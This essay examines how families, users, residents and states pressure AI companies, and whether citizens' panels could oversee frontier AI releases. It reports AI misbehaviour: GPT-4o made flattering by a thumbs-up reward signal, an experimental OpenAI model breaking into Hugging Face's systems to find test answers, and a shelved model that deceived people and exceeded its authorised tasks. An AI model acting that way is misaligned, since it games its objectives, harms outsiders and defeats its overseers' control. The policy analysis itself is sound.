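| September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches the controls and says it is working on age prediction |
| October 2025 | | California passes a companion chatbot law; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
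| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's limits take effect |
| January 2026 | | OpenAI begins moving users it judges to be under 18 to a restricted version |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; 42 states subpoena it | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The Raines' suit probably hastened OpenAI's parental controls, because the company announced them within days of the suit and launched them about a month later. But others were pressing the company at the same time. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports that the 44 state attorneys general promised to use "every facet" of their authority to protect children from predatory AI products. Character.AI attributed its change to news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit had been running for a year by then and had prompted some of that attention,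 so her influence was partly indirect.

California's law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. A state senator introduced the bill early in 2025, months before the Raines sued, so their case cannot have prompted it. Garcia, however, campaigned for it. The governor signed it and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept minors off most companion chatbots.

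OpenAI and Character.AI made these changes before any jury had found them liable, but the threat of liability was growing. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but The Next Web (2026) reports that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, which write their own text. It also reports that in March 2026 juries in two states found Meta and Google negligent over social media addiction in minors and awarded $381 million.

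### Whether the new safeguards work

The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media. Its testers gave ChatGPT a set of prompts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

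Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that called for it. Age prediction also failed. Testers who had registered as adults told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged this, but their accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing.

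The most worrying failure was in the parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute concluded that the system probably responds to an account's history rather than to how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before its parental controls were fully active. That would explain why the institute found that older accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. Testers could settle the question by having only harmless conversations on a linked account for several weeks, then bringing up suicide for the first time. The chatbot itself makes crisis referrals,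 so OpenAI's objection does not obviously explain the missed ones. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it assesses, so it has no clear financial motive to be harsh.

One good reason not to alert parents at the first worrying message is that most alerts could be false alarms. Suppose that in one week 100 of every 100,000 teenage users are in real danger, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Parents would receive 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. Waiting for a pattern would reduce the false alarms but miss a teenager who reveals a plan in a first conversation. Parents who don't know about the delay may assume that no alert means their child is safe.

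These results concern test conversations. They cannot show whether fewer teenagers now come to harm, which is what the parents who sued wanted.

### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined similar litigation against Meta in 2023. Interest in OpenAI extends beyond these eight states. In June, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena for a coalition of 42, demanding records on minors, on how OpenAI keeps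 users engaged, and on flattery by its chatbot, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the alleged incidents may predate the teen version, which gives OpenAI a partial defence. The states answer that nobody has shown the teen version to be less dangerous.

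Such suits can force large changes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. State attorneys general now back the parents' complaints, but they did not need the parents to prompt them. They had been warning AI companies since the summer of 2025 and already had the Meta litigation as a model.

### The protest over GPT-4o

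Some users loved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, but many of the suits against OpenAI concern it. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in the November suits accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

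On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably encouraged flattery and weakened the influence of the main score, which had held it back. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. It later called this "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

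On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained on Reddit. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reports that on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to restore the model for subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

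This is much better evidence of influence than anything from OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec. OpenAI reversed a decision about a day after carrying it out, and later said it had done so because of feedback from paying users (OpenAI, 2026). It is hard to think of another reason for so quick a reversal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported at the time that Altman also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

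Two studies of posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o suggest what the protesters wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users were angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them by subject. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.

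The posts in Wu's study came from only 6,270 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Like the forms people sent in during the British debate on GM crops, the posts show what committed people thought, not what most users wanted.

### When users' demands conflict with protection

Users wanted back a quality of GPT-4o that was close to the one that worried doctors and bereaved families. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima, describes a 42-year-old man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide and helped him make peace with his parents. It also quotes a support group that has compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These accounts don't show how often the model helped or harmed people. GPT-4o was the default model for over a year, so it would appear in many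 of the cases even if it were no worse than other models.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. This is a serious worry, because a company that gives in to such protests may find its most harmful models the hardest to withdraw. But manipulation doesn't explain every protest, since some users had built their work around the model. Sudden removal can also endanger someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis, so users had a safety argument for advance notice, though a weaker one for keeping the model indefinitely.

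OpenAI tried a compromise in September 2025. Users could still choose GPT-4o, but ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a conversation if it turned to a sensitive or emotional subject. This protected people when they were most at risk, but many of GPT-4o's admirers wanted it most for those conversations, and they protested again.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts on X reached their highest level, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

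The second protest may have failed because less money was at stake. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that OpenAI restored the model in August 2025 while users were cancelling subscriptions. By January only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, and OpenAI said newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. The protesters were also not very likely to leave. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about switching to an alternative, although people who had already left would have had less reason to use the hashtag.

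Lawyers for the families say their suits pushed OpenAI into retiring GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, which fits the lawyers' claim but does not prove it. OpenAI publicly cited low use and better replacements, not the suits. The families and the protesters wanted opposite things, and OpenAI alone decided how to weigh them.

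### Residents against data centres

Residents can sometimes stop an AI company's plans, because a developer needs land and permission to build on it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 US data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups. In the second quarter, Data Center Watch found 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

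These totals treat a short delay like a permanent refusal, and adding them up could count the same project twice if it was delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next. A stricter count by Relae covers only cancelled projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 from July to September 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

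The link between opposition and result is fairly clear for the eleven projects that governments stopped, though officials may have had doubts of their own. It is weaker for the five that developers withdrew. Relae attributes these withdrawals to local opposition too, but developers may also leave because they cannot get enough electricity or have found a better site. The dollar figures are planned investment, some of which will probably go to data centres elsewhere.

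State legislators have taken up the cause, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposing statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium.

The recorded objections are mainly about effects on the local area and on household bills. Data Center Watch lists energy, water, land use and electricity bills as the concerns of the wider organisations now joining local groups, and none of these is about what an AI model might do. Some residents may fear AI itself, but they have good reason to talk about water instead, because a planning board can usually consider what a building does to its surroundings and not what its computers calculate. Cambridge, by contrast, could regulate the gene-splicing experiments themselves because it had powers over public health.

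Cancelling a data centre could affect AI safety by making computing power scarcer and slowing the development of new models. But the company can build in another county or country, and a slower company does not necessarily test its models more carefully. Residents who block a data centre also have no say over the models the company trains elsewhere.

### Liability, revenue and land

| | Families | Users | Residents |
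|---|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Legal liability | Subscription revenue | Land-use law |
| What the company stands to lose | Damages, and control over its product if a court orders changes | Paying customers | A site |
| Clearest result | Parental controls soon after a suit | GPT-4o restored within days | Eleven projects stopped by local governments in three months |
| Evidence that pressure caused it | Moderate, because regulators were pressing too | Strong, from OpenAI's own account | Strong for refusals, weaker for withdrawals |

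Of the three kinds of pressure, land-use law gives lay people the firmest power, but it has the least to do with how a model behaves. Pressure through revenue worked fastest, but it favoured whatever paying customers enjoyed, and it gives each user very little power. AIDS patients could delay a trial by not enrolling because researchers had few other people to recruit, whereas OpenAI could lose most of the users who still liked GPT-4o and keep nearly all of its users.

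Liability is the form of pressure most directly tied to safety, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But someone usually has to be hurt before anyone can sue, so liability is poorly suited to a disaster that might happen only once. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so even the certainty of being sued would give it too little reason to be careful.

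The states are now trying to use their legal powers before such a disaster happens. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also complained of "cyberhacking agents". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless it can be shown to align with human values.

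That demand goes further than anything OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has asked the public about. It would put the burden of proof on the developer, as US law has done with drug companies since 1962. But the states are relying on laws against misleading consumers, and a judge might well decide that these do not cover research inside a company. A judge who sided with the states would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, which AI researchers have not settled.

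## Proposals to give the public a say over frontier AI safety

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a citizens' assembly on how fast to advance frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The assembly would represent all of humanity and be independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had suggested a version of this in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

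The new essay appeared on 23 September 2026. Eleven days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the kind of access to the company's systems that employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang doubted that this would end the race, because no company or country could be sure the others would slow down.

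### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The larger race also helps protect the domestic one from binding rules, because companies and officials argue that such rules would let China win.

People often compare such races to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang prefer to compare them to the stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. For AI, the stag is progress slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

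Some invented numbers show how doubt can cause a race that nobody wants. Suppose a company values the possible results like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

The company prefers to slow down if its rival does (4 compared with 3) and to race if its rival races (2 compared with 0). When it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If there are four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, and one racer is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just under two-thirds. The five companies would therefore race, even though they all want to slow down and are all fairly trustworthy.

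Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, meaning a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe.

But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and a company that can verify its rival has slowed down learns only that it can get ahead. The argument therefore depends on whether the people in charge prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump may only mean that he expects China to race, like a hunter in the stag hunt who no longer trusts the others to cooperate. But if he means it literally, he prefers the lead. Amodei's and Altman's statements fit the stag hunt better, although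 a chief executive risks little by saying that everyone should slow down.

Tang does not want all AI to slow down. Tang's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, prepared for a Japanese news programme, calls for speeding up safe uses such as translation and giving them the computing power meant for systems nobody understands.

### Whether an assembly could reassure rivals

The companies would invite the promised evaluators and set the limits that the evaluators judge them against. Landemore and Tang argue that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly could set those limits instead. Its members would not work for any of the companies and, if they served only once, would have no career to protect.

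An assembly could not find out on its own whether a company had secretly begun training a larger model. It would need inspectors, and the rivals would have to trust the inspectors as well as the assembly. So an assembly might help provide the witness that Landemore and Tang say is missing, but it would not help much with verification.

Governments may not accept a global citizens' assembly as a witness. If organisers drew 100 people from the world's population by lot, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The White House is very unlikely to let that group judge whether American companies were going too fast. Organisers could reserve more seats for Americans, but Beijing might then object, and members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to disagree with their governments. Rival governments would probably have more faith in inspectors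 they had chosen themselves.

An assembly within one country looks more promising for dealing with the race between that country's companies, because a randomly selected group of Americans would have no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic.

### What would bind a company or a state

Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from the same summer, proposes a three-stage process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online in real time. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. Landemore would like the UN to convene the global assembly.

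No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained weight over decades, though she admits that many countries that signed it violate it daily. She expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to be penalised, for example by exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. These penalties might worry a small country, but the United States designs most of the advanced chips, so nobody else could easily withhold them from it.

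In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang pointed to a stronger model, the Montreal Protocol. Under voluntary promises, whoever stops first falls behind. According to Tang, investors made companies replace the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer only after this international treaty had set a deadline. This is in slight tension with the claim that the players need assurance and not coercion. Governments wrote the treaty and took on obligations under it, and an assembly's findings would also need the backing of a treaty, a law or a contract.

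Few binding rules currently apply to the American companies. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as voluntary and only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' organisation works because a federal regulator supervises it, and the AI body has no such supervisor.

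The companies could sign a contract not to release any model that exceeded limits set by a citizens' panel, and pay for the panel as Alyeska pays for the council in Prince William Sound. But no federal law would back the contract, so they could leave it much more easily than Alyeska can. The government might also use competition law against companies that agreed to slow down together, and Trump has threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they try.

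An assembly would add little to what Washington already knows about public opinion. Hendrix cites five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The administration rejected a slowdown anyway. But an assembly could produce a specific proposal from people who had heard the arguments on both sides, which is more useful than a poll to a legislator looking for a proposal.

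### The Citizens' Track at the UN

Such an assembly could present its views at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 with more than 2,000 participants (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of these meetings. About thirty organisations support it, and the non-profit Connected by Data runs it for now.

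The campaign published a white paper on the opening day. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) summarises its plan, in which communities around the world hold their own assemblies and "docking points" connect these to the global talks. A docking point is a place in the official process where the assemblies' results have to arrive, such as a slot on the main agenda or a chance to shape the agenda beforehand. The campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), also asks for a record of how public input affected the discussions. This would be valuable because without it nobody can tell which assemblies had any influence.

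Davies gives several examples of what lay people can do. In 2023 a People's Panel on AI spent four days following the UK's AI Safety Summit, questioned experts who had attended it, and wrote recommendations. A global climate assembly linked to the UN's COP30 conference brought together 100 people, selected by lot, for more than 40 hours of learning. These two examples show that lay people can work through difficult material, but not that anyone acted on what they said. In a third, more than 1,000 students discussed AI in schools for the UK's education department over six weeks in 2025. Davies says this led to changes in government standards, but Davies's organisation worked on the project, so the assessment is not independent. The students were also discussing their own classrooms, which they know much better than most people know a frontier model.

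The UN does not appear to have agreed to any of the campaign's requests. According to the Global Network Initiative, the campaign helped to organise a meeting where the Dialogue's co-chairs spoke. At the end of July it was still publishing recommendations for the next Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that in November new co-chairs were working out how to prepare for it. A docking point would only let citizens advise a forum that cannot itself order a company to do anything.

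### Access, incident reports and authority to stop

A national parliament can give an overseer much more power than the UN can. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examines what British AI oversight lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has a strong reputation, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee found ten gaps, three of which would severely weaken any overseer, whether its members were engineers or people chosen by lot.

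The institute would need a legal right to examine models. Companies now choose whether to let it see a new model before release, so the company with the most to hide could refuse.

An overseer would also need compulsory incident reports. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a test. Tang writes that OpenAI admitted to earlier cheating in its own report, and that this case came to light only because it had harmed an outside company. An overseer that learns about failures only when they harm outsiders will miss those contained within the company.

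The third gap is that the institute currently has no authority to stop a company from going ahead with a model the institute thinks is unsafe. The timing of this power matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A British power would also be limited because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could keep a model off its own market but could not stop an American company from training it.

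The committee does not list public participation among the ten gaps. It wants decisions about acceptable risk to "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research, innovation and academic institutions. It does propose better redress for people harmed by AI and more protection for whistleblowers, but redress comes after something has gone wrong, and the whistleblower protections are for people who work in the industry.

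Leaving the decision to ministers is reasonable, since most ministers and MPs are also lay people in this field and, unlike a citizens' panel, can be voted out. But the first gap on the committee's list is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Parliament could ask a citizens' panel to propose those definitions and require ministers to give reasons for departing from them. The panel would then have some influence, but elected politicians would still make the final decision.

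### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent decision shows which questions such a panel could answer. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

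| Part of the decision | Question | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests showed | How often did the model deceive people or exceed its authority, and would it do so in real use? | Specialists, including some who do not depend on OpenAI |
| How much risk was acceptable | Was that rate low enough, considering what people would gain from the model? | A lay panel |
| Who bore the risk | Would the harm fall on people who had chosen to use the model, or on others? | A lay panel, after specialists had explained how harm could happen |

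OpenAI answered all three questions itself. The second is a value judgement, and Austin quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Many people might agree, but knowing how to build a model does not qualify anyone to decide this for other people.

The panel would need the test results in a form it could weigh. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000. If people give it ten million tasks a day, it will do so 1,000 times a day on average, and if one in 1,000 of those cases does serious damage, there will be about one serious case a day. Specialists would have to estimate both rates and say how unsure they were. An electrician or a nurse could then judge as well as an engineer whether one serious case a day is too many. The panel would also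 want the same figures for the model already on sale, some real examples of the deception, an account of what people would lose by waiting, and the opinion of any evaluator who disagreed with OpenAI.

People who use a model have at least agreed to its terms, unlike a hospital or small business whose computers the model breaks into. A panel might reasonably accept a risk to willing users that it would refuse to impose on outsiders.

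A new panel would need several days to learn the basics, as the People's Panel did in 2023. A standing panel that already knew them could probably rule on one model in two or three days. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so a panel would have had time to study the September results before the next decision. The panel could rule faster if it had set its limits in advance, since specialists would only have to check whether the model met them.

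A panel that agreed with OpenAI's standards would have changed nothing here, because the company held the model back anyway. A panel would matter if a company wanted to release a model that had failed its standards, or lowered those standards so that the model passed. A panel with a say only over release would also have no control over an unreleased model, which could still escape during testing or cause harm when staff use it. The Commons committee counts weak controls on internal use as another of its ten gaps.

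### Speed, trade secrets and dangerous information

Even a standing panel would be too slow in an emergency. If a model is breaking into other companies' systems, officials or company staff should shut it down within minutes, under rules that a panel has helped to write. The panel can review afterwards whether they followed those rules. For ordinary releases, DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may slow things down just enough for legitimacy and safety. A few days' delay seems acceptable for a model that millions of people will use. Slowness is a bigger problem for the limits themselves. If models learn to recognise a test, a limit based on that test soon becomes meaningless, so the panel would have to meet again whenever specialists changed the tests.

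Companies will object to showing their methods to members of the public, and their training methods would indeed be worth a lot to a competitor. The panel would not need to see those, because it would be considering what the model does and whom it could hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised evaluators far more access than a panel would want. The harder problem is that a company could call an embarrassing result a trade secret. The overseer should therefore decide what to remove from the panel's papers, which would require the legal right of access that the Commons committee found missing.

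Some test results are dangerous to share. A report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might contain part of the recipe. A panel could instead see a summary of how much further beginners got with the model's help than without it, with the steps left out. The residents who helped to choose how the US Army destroyed its nerve agent did not need to know how to make it. But a panel that sees only summaries has to trust whoever wrote them. It could appoint an adviser with security clearance to read the full results and judge whether the summaries are fair, much as those residents had their own technical consultant.

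### Experts, affected people and organisers

Few people can interpret alignment tests well, and many of them work for AI companies. Teaching a panel takes them away from testing models, but probably not for long, since someone has to explain the results clearly to ministers anyway and one briefing can serve both. Their ties to the industry are more worrying, because a panel that hears only from company researchers may adopt the companies' assumptions. Those researchers do not all agree, though. Tang quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When experts disagree that seriously, a panel should hear several of them debate.

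It is also unclear whom a panel on frontier AI should include. The Cumbrian farmers and the fishing towns of Prince William Sound had a clear stake, knowledge of their own surroundings and, in Alaska, organisations to speak for them. If AI endangers everyone, no group has a special claim to a seat. Random selection handles this fairly well, since a sample can represent a whole population when nobody can say who is most affected, but it cannot supply the kind of knowledge the farmers had. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so lay people have less to add to the facts about that danger than the farmers had about sheep. They can contribute more on ordinary harms, since a school secretary or a hospital's network manager knows what a computer break-in would disrupt. Organisers could reserve some seats for people like them.

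A random sample of the public also has no movement behind it. AIDS activists could threaten to boycott a trial, but 100 strangers who meet for a week and then go home have no similar leverage. Their influence would depend on a law, or on campaigners willing to take up their findings.

The organisers could also decide the result in advance, since they usually choose the question, the experts and the facilitators. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists resistance to capture among the benefits of participation. This is plausible for the members, because lobbyists cannot know beforehand whom the lottery will pick, but that protection does not extend to the organisers. Landemore's first stage looks especially vulnerable to capture, because AI companies would question their own users and their models would summarise the answers. Chatbot users may also think differently about AI from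 people who avoid chatbots.

Landemore recognises much of this. She cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than any society's. She suggests having models from several companies debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control the models. She also replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, so the precedent offers little reassurance if the danger could arrive within a decade.

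Like a company, an organiser who expects AI to kill everyone could tilt the result, for example by inviting only witnesses who agree. To guard against this, each side could name some of the experts, and panel members could call others. A government could also ask an AI company and a group campaigning for a pause to run separate panels on the same question, with members drawn from the same lottery. Either side would find it hard to blame the organisers if both panels gave the same answer, while opposite answers would give the government good reason not to treat either as the public's view.
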